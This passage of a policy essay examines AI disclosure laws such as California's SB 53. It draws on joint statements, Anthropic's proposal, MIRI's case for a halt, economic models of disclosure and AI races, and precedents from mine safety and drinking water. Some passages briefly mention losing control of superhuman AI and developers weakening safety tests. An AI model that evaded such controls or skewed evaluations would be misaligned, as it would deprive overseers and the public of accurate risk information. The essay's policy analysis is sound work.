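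The second statement brought together people who disagree more sharply. In November 2025 Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in the magazine Asterisk. Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect slow progress, wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress then accelerates dramatically. When they wrote the joint text, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do was 2030, Lifland's was 2035 and Larsen's was 2033. Kapoor and Narayanan expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

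All of them agreed that the law should require frontier developers to be open about their safety measures, and that developers should publish detailed reports on why they believe their systems are safe. They also wanted independent auditors to evaluate systems during and at the end of training, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and legal safe harbours for outside researchers. They all thought rapid, secret improvement in AI capabilities would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. To prevent it, they wanted the public to learn quickly about capability trends, safety incidents and evaluation results.

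This package includes more than SB 53, which requires no audit. Supporters of SB 53 can cite the joint text to support disclosure, but not to argue that disclosure alone is enough.

The two sides disagree about what happens once AI becomes very capable. Kapoor and Narayanan think that controls other than alignment will help manage the effects of AI systems. The *AI 2027* team accepts this for weaker systems but expects such controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, rejects six of the other side's theses, including the view that society shouldn't prepare for risks that are not immediate enough. The joint text contains no thresholds, deadlines or penalties, and its signatories did not agree on what a government should do after an alarming report.

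The two statements are also not independent evidence, because Kokotajlo signed both. Although the signatories of the second wrote that many policies make sense in any future, their short-term forecasts were closer to each other than their reputations suggest. None of them thought AI matching the best humans was likely to arrive before 2029. Three of them had attended a two-day workshop in July 2025 to look for strong disagreements about the near term, and were surprised to find none. So some of their agreement on policy may come from a shared forecast for the next few years.

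### What different supporters want companies to disclose

Anthropic published its own proposal in July 2025. It described disclosure as an interim step while industry, governments and academics work out safety standards and ways of testing models, which could take months or years. Anthropic thought rigid government standards would be counterproductive because testing methods become outdated within months. It still wanted a law because companies could otherwise withdraw voluntary disclosures as their models became more powerful. It also argued that a single catastrophic failure could halt progress for decades.

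Its proposal resembles SB 53 more than it resembles either joint statement:

| | Ball–Kokotajlo proposal, 2024 | *Common Ground* text, 2025 | Anthropic's proposal, 2025 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Assumes that companies have one | Companies must be open about safety measures | Public, with a statement that the company complies | Public, and the company must follow it |
| Dangerous capability found before release | Public learns when the company first observes it | Capability trends and test results reach the public quickly | Public learns at release | Public learns at release; the state gets confidential summaries of risk from internal use |
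| Goals the company trains into the model | Public | Public | Not included | Not included |
| Outside audit | Not included | During and after training | Not included | Not included |
| Whistleblowers | Protections from SB 1047 | Stronger protections | A ban on lying about compliance, so that existing protections apply | Protections for staff who work on the most serious risks |

Early public warning was the main thing lost between the joint statements and the statute, since both Anthropic's proposal and California's law let companies wait until release to inform the public.

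Supporters also disagree about what form the documents should take. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* warns that asking researchers for a safety case gets them into the habit of arguing that their model is safe.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the science is immature but is less optimistic. It criticises OpenAI's federal blueprint for listing obligations, including comparable transparency reports and evaluations of severe risks, that depend on methods nobody has developed yet. Anthropic's flexible rules avoid this problem because they don't require comparable reports, but that makes it hard for readers to tell which company is safer.

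### Who receives the information

In the comments on the post *What AI companies should do* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), one commenter suggested that the main downside of transparency for a company is the risk that the government will regulate it once officials understand the dangers. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that this "depends on the type of transparency."

If a company informs one government office and spends little staff time on it, the main effect is that the government may eventually become much better informed. Greenblatt thought this was probably good. A company might still dislike it, both because it fears safety rules and because an alarmed government could merge the companies into a national programme to build more powerful AI faster. Public discussion of risks can damage a company's reputation. Strong whistleblower rules can lead to leaked secrets, while purely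 internal channels avoid leaks but put almost no pressure on the company as a whole. Outside inspectors can cause a company trouble later if they disagree with it about safety.

Greenblatt was writing about what companies should do voluntarily, but the distinction applies equally to laws. SB 53's confidential summaries belong to his first type, while its model reports expose companies to public criticism. Someone could sensibly support one and oppose the other, so a general statement in favour of "transparency" reveals little about which rules a person supports.

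In the same discussion, Stein-Perlman wrote that the less he trusts a company, the more he wants it to be transparent. A reliably responsible company may see little need for transparency. The companies whose disclosures matter most are the least likely to volunteer them, which is a reason to require disclosure by law. Even then, they can comply while disclosing little. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Elon Musk's company xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its practices in cursory and general terms.

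### Critics who want binding limits or a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, thinks that AI more capable than humans at everything would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it soon. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) set out the institute's case against leaving AI development mostly to companies. Of the four scenarios they compare, they call the one closest to today's situation, in which the government intervenes only lightly, "extremely unsafe". In their own judgment, the risks of misuse and of losing control of AI are high in that scenario, but both would be low if countries built the means to stop AI development and then used them.

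They object that current methods cannot reliably distinguish AI development that will lead to misaligned systems from development that won't. If so, a developer can report everything it knows and still not know whether its next model is safe. They also list ways a company could make its test results look better, such as making little effort to find dangerous abilities, giving outside testers a weaker version of the model, or leaving out important results. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) then drafted the institute's preferred remedy, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would halt dangerous advances until development could proceed without these risks.

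MIRI's researchers still see some value in disclosure. Barnett and Scher mention reporting requirements, along with export controls, as light measures that might make it easier to build the means for a halt later. In MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a staff member writing in a personal capacity calls a federal disclosure bill a great first step that does not by itself prevent superintelligence. But that bill would require much more than SB 53. Developers would have to give the Department of Energy detailed information, including a model's weights and architecture, before deploying it, and the department would have to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress within 360 days. The post criticises the bill for not covering training and internal use.

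For someone with these views, the value of disclosure depends almost entirely on whether it makes a halt more likely. Suppose she puts the chance of catastrophe at 50 per cent without a halt and 10 per cent with one, and thinks a halt is 10 per cent likely. The overall risk is then 46 per cent. If alarming reports raise the chance of a halt to 13 per cent, the risk falls to 44.8 per cent, which is a large benefit for a law that costs little. If legislators instead conclude that they have dealt with the problem, and the chance of a halt drops to 7 per cent, the risk rises to 47.2 per cent. She could call the same law a first step or a distraction, depending on how she expects politicians to react.

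Other critics want binding rules short of a halt. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* compares SB 53 with nuclear regulation, which relies on inspections and safety committees as well as reports, and concludes that the California law is not enough. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law lacks standards and outside verification. The group expects that without verification, the state will enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

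As the group's title suggests, a weak rule can do a lot of harm if Congress adopts it and overrides stronger state laws, though it does little harm as an addition to other rules. Bullock, who supports disclosure and approves of SB 53's light touch, called the June draft of the Obernolte–Trahan bill the best federal framework for frontier AI safety that anyone had proposed, in part because the Commerce Department could have set a minimum quality for safety frameworks and model reports. He still judged the draft worse than nothing as written, because for three years it would have overridden any state law that specifically regulates AI development.

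### Critics who see needless cost or self-interest

Companies and trade groups have objected from the other direction. Venture capital firms and tech associations fought SB 1047 in public, largely over its liability provisions. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, industry lobbyists complained about SB 53 more quietly, mostly in Senator Wiener's office. They argued that the bill would produce needless paperwork, expose trade secrets and add to a patchwork of state laws.

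The complaint about paperwork is weak, since several companies had already published similar documents. Developers can redact trade secrets, although any useful description of a model's abilities may still give competitors a hint. The complaint that state laws create a patchwork is stronger, even though the three laws are so similar. But it also supports a single federal disclosure rule, which some who make the complaint would not welcome.

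Some critics suspect that large AI companies support these rules to burden their rivals. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture by spreading fear. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, or a few firms in it, bends regulation to its own advantage.

Anthropic certainly had less to lose than a company that published nothing, because it modelled its proposal on its own practice. There is less reason to suspect self-interest where start-ups are concerned, because Anthropic wanted to exempt small developers. It suggested cut-offs of roughly $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research or equipment. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) also argues that frontier AI laws should cover large developers, not particular models or uses. Neither scheme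 would burden a small firm that adapts someone else's model.

The spending cut-off is more awkward for Anthropic. If spending alone were enough to bring a developer under the rules, they would cover a new laboratory with billions from investors and hardly any sales, the kind of rival an established company might worry about. California's revenue threshold would miss such a laboratory. There is a good safety reason to cover it, since a developer's lack of sales does not make its model less dangerous. A company that wanted to hamper competitors and one that wanted to reduce risk could therefore propose the same clause, and a legislator who knew the motive would still not know whether to adopt it.

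### What agreement can show

Surveys have a similar limitation. In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. The 51 who replied rated their agreement with 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do. About 98 per cent agreed, somewhat or strongly, that those companies should assess risks before releasing a model, test for dangerous capabilities and let third parties audit their models. But on average the respondents agreed with all 50 statements, and they did not have to choose between measures, so their answers don't show which ones they would put first. The survey also predates every law discussed here, and it asked about good practice, which people may support without wanting to make it compulsory.

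Journalists can also make agreement look broader than it is. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* describes a growing coalition for transparency and counts the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus among its members. In the testimony it cites, Marcus called for independent oversight, which is a stronger demand. A reader commented that "we need transparency" was becoming something of a mantra, and asked how companies could share test results without leaking them to rivals or hostile states.

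People will sign almost anything that seems harmless, so their support is weaker evidence that a measure is valuable than that it is harmless. Suppose a proposed measure is equally likely to be valuable, harmless but useless, or harmful. A panel of people with different forecasts supports 95 per cent of the valuable measures it considers, 85 per cent of the useless ones and 10 per cent of the harmful ones. If the panel supports a measure, the chance that it is harmful falls from 33 per cent to about 5 per cent, but the chance that it is valuable rises only to 50 per cent, and the chance that it is useless rises to about 45 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the panel has nothing to lose by supporting a useless measure.

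Disclosure is unusually easy to support because each side can expect the reports to prove it right. Kapoor and Narayanan presumably expect years of reports that show no sudden leap in capabilities. *AI 2027* forecasts a future in which the reports would presumably be alarming. The two sides can't both be right, and whichever is wrong will be tempted to explain the reports away.

Support for disclosure rules is more convincing when it requires some sacrifice. A company that endorses a duty it doesn't yet meet, or an advocate of a halt who spends limited campaigning time on a disclosure bill, gives better evidence of support than someone who adds their name to a joint letter.

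People who disagree could also commit to a response before the reports arrive. Stein-Perlman recommends that companies decide in advance which safety measures they will take if particular warning signs appear. He thinks this should satisfy both people who expect the signs and people who don't, since the second group expects the measures never to be needed. Legislators could try the same with disclosure by specifying in law which reported results would trigger an audit or a licence requirement. Agreement on that clause would be much stronger evidence of common ground between the two camps than their agreement that companies should publish more.

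## When disclosure is withheld, misread or raises risk: models and laboratory tests

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, firms would publish even their bad news voluntarily, which would make a disclosure law unnecessary. Frontier AI developers do not meet those conditions, so there is a good case for requiring them to publish. But laboratory experiments suggest that readers often misjudge both what they are told and what is left out. In some models of an AI race, disclosure also makes a disaster more likely, although most of what current laws make public is not the kind of information that has this effect.

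### Why silence should give a firm away

Suppose four firms sell similar products that score 80, 60, 40 and 20 for safety. Each firm knows its own score and can prove it. Buyers know the four scores but not which firm has which, and they pay more for a safer product. If every firm stays silent, buyers value each product at the average, 50. The firm with 80 does better by publishing its score. The other three now average 40, so the firm with 60 publishes too. That leaves two firms with an average of 30, so the firm with 40 publishes. Buyers can then work out that the silent firm scored 20, so it gains nothing by staying silent.

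Economists call this process unravelling. It needs several conditions:

- The firm knows how good its product is, and buyers know that it knows.
- The firm can prove what it discloses.
- Disclosure costs nothing.
- The people whose opinion matters to the firm agree on what counts as good news.
- Those people notice silence and assume the worst.

All of these are doubtful for AI developers. A developer that has never tested whether its model can help someone make a pathogen doesn't know the answer, and outsiders can't distinguish it from a developer that ran the test and disliked the result. Suppose there are many firms, equally divided among the four scores, and half of them have not run the test. An untested product is worth 50 on average. Firms that know they have 80 or 60 still publish. Everyone else stays silent, and buyers value a silent firm's product at about 43, because two-thirds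 of the silent firms have no result. A firm that knows its score is 40 now prefers silence, so unravelling stops halfway and buyers can't tell firms with poor results from untested ones.

Harm to the firm from publishing has a similar effect. A detailed report can help competitors, criminals and opposing lawyers. If publishing takes 15 points from a firm in the original example, the firms with 80 and 60 still publish. The firm with 40 stays silent, because publishing would leave it with 25 and it can get 30 by staying silent alongside the worst firm.

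Outsiders can't repeat most of the tests, so the results are also hard to verify. SB 53 helps by forbidding materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but California does not require anyone to check them.

The condition that buyers care about safety is probably the least well met. A company that buys a coding assistant bears almost none of the risk that a stranger will use the same model to build a weapon, so it has little reason to pay more for a model with a lower catastrophic risk, or to punish a developer for not disclosing that risk. Some customers might even prefer a model because its developer reported exceptional hacking ability. If buyers in the example paid the same for every score, no firm would gain by publishing its score, and unravelling would never start. Employees, investors and officials may care more than customers do, which could explain why several developers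 published safety plans before any law required them.

### Do people read silence as bad news?

The economists Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the last condition in the laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* Participants played a simple game in which a sender held private information and could either reveal it to a receiver or withhold it. According to the theory, receivers should assume the worst when a sender stays silent, so senders should reveal nearly everything.

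Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Jin and colleagues also asked participants what they expected the other side to do. How much the senders withheld was closely related to how they thought receivers would react, and on average they were right. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told, at least when they did not get repeated feedback, and senders hid bad news because they expected it to work.

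In the four-firm example, suppose buyers are somewhat suspicious and value a silent firm's product at 45. The firms whose products are worth 40 and 20 both stay silent, and buyers overvalue them by 15 points on average. If buyers become more suspicious and lower that value to 35, the firm at 40 publishes and only the worst firm stays silent. A moderate increase in scepticism can therefore reveal a good deal of information without a new legal duty.

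The importance of feedback is discouraging for catastrophic risks, where feedback can take decades to arrive. A customer of a secretive restaurant finds out fairly soon whether the food is bad. If each of five poorly documented AI models had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, readers would wait about 20 years on average for the first one. Meanwhile, the uneventful years would lead them to believe that vague reports are harmless.

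An article on VoxEU about the experiment concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence." For AI, a state could publish a standard form with a line for each test it expects, so that readers could see which lines a company left blank. SB 53 does part of this for safety frameworks by listing what they must describe. For model reports, it requires summaries of whatever assessments the developer made, which makes a missing assessment harder to notice. The right to redact adds to the difficulty because readers can't tell whether a company removed a passage to protect a trade secret or to avoid embarrassment.

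### When candour makes advice worse

Readers can also give a company too much credit for what it does disclose. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) studied advisers with a conflict of interest, who gain if their clients get things wrong in a particular direction. The usual remedy is to make the adviser disclose the conflict so that the client can allow for it.

Cain and colleagues found that clients generally did not discount advice enough after learning of an adviser's conflict of interest, and that disclosure could make the advice itself more biased. Advisers who had disclosed a conflict felt morally licensed to exaggerate because they had warned the client. They also had a strategic reason to exaggerate, which was to offset the discount they expected clients to apply. Their 2011 paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, added further studies of both mechanisms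 and a model of when disclosure backfires.

In an experiment by Deck and Tracy, reported in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, agents gave clients information about the values of jars of coins and had an interest in making a particular jar seem more valuable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a jar holds $20. An adviser who has disclosed nothing claims that it holds $24, and the client believes it. An adviser who has disclosed the conflict claims $29, and the client takes off $3 and settles on $26. The warned client's estimate is $6 too high, compared with $4 without the warning. The warning would have helped only if the client had taken off more than the extra $5.

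Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge evidence that feedback, sanctions and social norms can soften the perverse effects of disclosure, but argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Deck and Tracy, whose agents had reputations to protect, think mandatory disclosure can make a conflict worse and may be unnecessary where agents compete for clients. Competition helps less with AI, because a reputation for honesty depends on clients eventually finding out whether they were told the truth, and AI developers' clients are less likely to find out.

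These results apply only loosely to SB 53, which requires developers to disclose facts about their models, not to admit that they profit from them, which everyone already knows. Even so, a company that has published a frank warning might feel entitled to release the model anyway, and readers might take the frankness as a sign that the model is safe. No experiment described here tested these possibilities in an AI company.

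### How knowing your rival can raise the danger

Competitors also read safety reports. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which better information about rivals can lead AI developers to take more risks.

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 70 per cent chance that its AI works as intended and a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

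A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a successful AI. The number *e* measures enmity, from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

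If a team knows only its own capability, *x*, its best safety level rises with *x*, because a capable team can be careful and still expect to win. With *n* teams and hostility *e*, the best level is *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. For two completely hostile teams, that is half of *x*.

If both teams' capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the gap between them, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the second team has to reduce its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then roughly its payoff. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), so it prefers to hold back as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*. That is therefore the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken.

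In this model, making capabilities public can greatly raise or lower the chance of disaster, depending on how close the race is. If two completely hostile teams have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.3, with *μ* at 2, and each knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20 per cent. If both capabilities are public, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.3, the size of the gap between the teams, and the chance of disaster rises to 70 per cent. With capabilities of 1.2 and 0.1, the leader chooses 0.6 when information is private, for a 40 per cent chance of disaster. When information is public, it sees that its rival can't catch up and takes every precaution, which reduces the chance of disaster to zero.

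Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall chance of disaster. These figures for two teams follow from the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived:

| Maximum capability (*μ*) | *e* = 1, private | *e* = 1, public | *e* = 0.5, private | *e* = 0.5, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 42% | 19% | 23% |
| 4 | 8% | 23% | 5% | 12% |

A higher *μ* means that capability matters more than cutting corners, so the risk falls in every column, but more slowly when information is public. The danger under private information comes from a weak winner, which requires both teams to be weak, while under public information the teams only need to be close in capability.

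In Armstrong and colleagues' model, publishing capabilities can lower risk as well as raise it, although they conclude that danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. At moderate enmity and a *μ* of 1, publication reduces the risk from 56 to 42 per cent. The teams are safest when they don't know even their own capability, and much of the added danger comes from learning it. At full enmity and a *μ* of 2, the risk is zero if no team knows any team's capability, 33 per cent once each knows its own, and 42 per cent once each also knows its rival's. A disclosure law can be responsible only for the last increase, because developers already test their own models.

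The risk also depends on the number of teams. With five completely hostile teams and a *μ* of 2, it is about 67 per cent whether information is private or public. At a *μ* of 4, it is 33 per cent with private information and 45 per cent with public information.

### What changes when the better team can lose

In that model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Research rarely works like that. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the set-up, with two states as the competitors, but allowed the weaker side to get lucky. If the two scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state's chance of winning is

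exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)).

The number *m* is the race's decisiveness. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 77 per cent when it is 6, and 98 per cent when it is 20.

If the race is not very decisive, a state gains little by reducing safety. Suppose two equally capable states have an enmity, *e*, of 0.9 and both begin with complete safety, which gives each an expected payoff of 0.55. If one reduces its safety to 0.9 and *m* is 6, its chance of winning rises to 65 per cent and its payoff to 0.62. If *m* is 1, its chance of winning rises only to 52 per cent and its payoff falls to 0.52, so it does better to stay safe. For two states that know they are equal, the model gives a safety level of 2/(*me*), capped at 1. With enmity at 0.9, safety is complete when *m* is below about 2.2, but falls to 0.74 when *m* is 3 and 0.37 when it is 6.

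In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, with a *μ* of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is safer than private information until *m* reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. At the extreme, where the higher score always wins, the risk calculated from the 2013 model's formulas is about 49 per cent with either public or private information. Public information can therefore be worse, but in this example it is not much worse across the whole range of decisive races.

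They also considered the case where the loser's tests, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. This seems closer to AI, where a company in second place also trains and releases powerful models. Both sides then take fewer precautions, since each gets only part of the benefit of its own care. In the version where neither state knows its capability, with enmity at 0.9, the chosen safety level is 45 per cent lower if winner and loser are equally responsible for the risk, unless the cap at complete safety applies.

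The paper illustrates the model with arms races. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented that race. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957, by contrast, was a public demonstration that intensified competition. It showed the Americans that they were close behind, and they sped up a satellite programme that President Eisenhower had not treated as urgent.

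These cases make the mechanism plausible, but they are weak tests of the model. They consist of one selected example for each combination of a small or large gap with public or private information. The missile case also concerns how many weapons a country built more than how carefully it developed them. Its most useful lesson for AI policy is that unverified boasting can start a race just as a real lead can. Audited capability claims might calm rivals who would otherwise believe the marketing.

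It is hard to say whether AI is now a decisive race. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that competitors who expect fast, certain progress probably believe that *m* is high. By that standard, the company heads who expect AGI within a few years are in the dangerous range. In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues contrasted media hype with experts who thought transformative AI was decades away, but many forecasts have shortened since. However, several AI companies can sell similar products at the same time, so a company that finishes second may lose much less than the models assume. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not in a competitor's own interest, partly because it provokes opponents to race as well. A developer convinced of that would have little reason to cut corners, whatever it knew about its rivals.

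Real people may not give up when they fall behind. In the theoretical study *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a lagging state waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology, provided that it is not very capable or that hostility is only moderate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested behaviour directly by having pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe development brought faster progress and more immediate reward but added to the player's own risk, which was capped at 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Participants' unsafe choices seem to have come partly from early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, not just from a taste for risk.

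If that is how developers react, disclosing a wide gap between them might frighten the one behind instead of calming it. But the experiment varied only the maximum risk, not what participants knew about each other, so it can't show whether secrecy would have made them more careful. The risk also fell on the participant who took it, while an AI disaster would hurt everyone.

### Capabilities and safety practice

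The race models examine what happens when rivals learn how capable a developer is. A disclosure law can also require a developer to describe how it tests its AI systems, guards them and decides whether to release them. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argues that openness about safety measures and goals is plausibly good in both the short and the long run, but that openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could tighten the competition just when advanced AI arrives. A developer that used a safety method that slowed it down could then be unable to win.

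Bostrom therefore favours partial openness, which would let outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals. But keeping everything else secret could concentrate the power to create AGI in a few hands, which many people justifiably fear, as Krakovna (2016) notes in *Clopen AI*.

SB 53 mostly follows this division, whether or not its drafters had it in mind:

| Information | What rivals could learn from it | Who receives it |
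|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Mainly safety practice | The public |
| Model report | Safety practice and some dangerous capabilities | The public, by the time of release |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Possibly the capabilities of unreleased models | The state, in confidence |
| Critical safety incidents | Failures of control, and perhaps capabilities | The state, in confidence |
| Source code, weights and training methods | How to build a similar model | Nobody; the act does not require it |

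By the time the public reads a model report, rivals can usually test the model themselves, so they learn less from the report than the public does. The information most likely to set off a race is that a company has something much better in-house, and that goes only to the state. New York and Illinois divide information between the public and the state in much the same way.

This objection applies more strongly to the Ball–Kokotajlo proposal, because the public would learn of a major new capability before release. An anonymous announcement would hide which company was ahead, but every company that had not reached the capability would still learn that it was behind. However, the announcement would give officials and the public the early warning that SB 53 leaves out. Sending it confidentially to a regulator would keep most of that benefit if the regulator could act on the information, and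 little otherwise.

A safety finding can also reveal a capability, as in "Our model can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software." A developer can reveal less by publishing a summary that describes the danger and the safeguard but not the method, although competitors will still learn that the result is possible.

Disclosing safety practices could also help rivals agree to maintain safety, a possible benefit that the race models mostly leave out. In the 2013 model, two equally capable and completely hostile teams both end up with no safety and a payoff of 0. If both kept complete safety, each would have an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. Neither team will do this alone, but one might agree to it if it could see that the other was keeping to the agreement. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise note that where agreements are possible, states can sometimes do better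 by making their choices depend on each other's behaviour.

A developer that sees a rival's precautions cannot rely on them, because the rival can drop them later. SB 53 gives some assurance by binding large developers to their frameworks, but they can weaken a framework first and announce the change later. Competitors would then see the weaker standard and might copy it. Requiring developers to give notice before weakening a commitment would make conditional promises easier to keep.

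### From the model to a handful of companies

In the race models, information reaches only the competitors. None of the models includes a regulator, court or public that can respond, so they can measure the harm disclosure does through racing but not the benefit of prompting a safeguard. A legislator has to weigh that harm against the value of warning a government that will act.

The models also hold secrecy fixed, so they leave out the effect of racing on what companies publish. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race is likely to promote secrecy and so make public debate about the risks harder. If so, voluntary disclosure will tend to shrink as the danger grows, which is a reason to require disclosure by law while companies are still fairly willing to accept it.

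Frontier companies test each other's products, hire each other's staff and sell to the same customers, so they already know much more about each other than the teams in the private-information case. A public report on an AI model therefore adds less danger than the jump from private to public information suggests. But in the theoretical models, both sides get the same information, which may not happen under a law. A foreign developer not covered by the state laws could read American reports and publish nothing itself.

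Laboratory participants, often students, play for small sums and usually decide alone, while a developer's report passes through researchers, executives and lawyers who may have billions of dollars at stake. Lawyers may be better than students at finding what they can legally leave out. A company also has employees who might object or report it, and it expects to deal with the same regulator for years. Journalists and officials who read these reports for a living are probably more suspicious of a gap than someone playing the game for the first time. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people can overlook missing information than of how often specialist readers do.

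## What disclosure laws did in other fields

Legislators have long made mining companies, water utilities, restaurants and hospitals publish unflattering information about themselves, and economists have measured the effects. Some of these laws seem to have made mines or tap water safer. A famous success story about restaurants looks doubtful on re-examination, and a law on heart surgery probably harmed the sickest patients. The closest precedent for AI, a New York City law on hiring software, led to little disclosure. The two laws with the most convincing evidence of success added publicity to safety standards that governments already enforced, which SB 53 does not do.

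Researchers can't observe what would have happened without a law, so they usually compare changes at the organisations it covers with changes at similar organisations it doesn't cover. If accidents fall by 30 per cent where the law applies and by 20 per cent elsewhere, they attribute the extra 10 percentage points to the law. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, works only if both groups would have changed at the same rate without the law.

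### Mine-safety records in financial reports

After a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010, Congress included a section on mine safety in that year's Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about the financial industry. The section requires mine owners that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include serious safety citations, proposed penalties and deaths in their regular financial reports. If an inspector issues an imminent danger order, the owner must announce it in a separate filing within four business days. The federal mine inspectorate had published the same records on its website since 2000, so the rule revealed almost nothing new, but it combined each company's records and put them where investors would see them.

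*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared the mines of the 151 companies under this duty with mines whose owners did not report to the SEC. After the law, the companies' mines received about 11 per cent fewer citations per hour of inspection and had 13 per cent fewer injuries, relative to the other mines.

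Pressure from investors may explain part of this. A company's shares fell 0.41 per cent on average when it announced an imminent danger order. Mutual funds also cut their holdings in those quarters, especially funds that promise socially responsible investment. Investors reacted more strongly when a citation appeared both in a filing and on the inspectorate's website than when it appeared only on the website.

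The main reason to doubt this result is that public anger over the disaster might have pushed companies with outside shareholders to improve faster than other owners even without the rule. Christensen and colleagues found that the two groups' safety records had moved together from 2000 until the law. Both groups had also responded similarly to a 2006 mine-safety act, which followed fatal accidents too but applied to every mine. Neither check is conclusive, partly because the 2006 accidents killed half as many people, but together they make the result fairly credible. Citations that companies don't have to report did not increase, so inspectors were probably not just downgrading serious violations.

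The extra safety cost money. In coal mines, where researchers could measure output reliably, productivity fell enough to raise labour costs by about 0.9 per cent of revenue. The SEC had expected the paperwork to be cheap, since owners could take the records from the inspectorate's website. Supporters of AI disclosure therefore can't show that a rule is cheap just by adding up the hours companies spend on documents, because any changes it causes in companies' behaviour also cost money. A rule that costs almost nothing may have little effect on that behaviour.

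### Drinking-water reports

In 1996 Congress amended the Safe Drinking Water Act to make community water systems report to their customers every year on water quality, including any violation of federal standards. The first reporting year was 1998. Systems with up to 500 customers only had to supply a report on request. Larger ones had to publish it in a local newspaper, those with at least 10,000 customers had to mail it, and those with at least 100,000 also had to post it online.

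*The impacts of the "right to know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts and estimated that the larger utilities, which had to mail their reports, reduced their total violations by 30 to 44 per cent. *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2023) examined the whole country. It matched systems above each size threshold with systems below it that had similar characteristics and similar records before the law. Disclosure reduced violations of health standards by about a third, and the reduction lasted at least four years. The method of delivery mattered less than the duty to disclose.

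Customers can't have caused much of this by taking their business elsewhere. Nearly every water system is a local monopoly, and drinking accounts for perhaps 3 per cent of the water a household uses, so a utility would sell only slightly less if everyone switched to drinking bottled water. Political pressure is a possible cause, but the effect did not vary with the demographics or party affiliation of the people a system served. Baker and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that utilities learned about their own operations by measuring and reporting violations, but the study had no data on those operations to test this.

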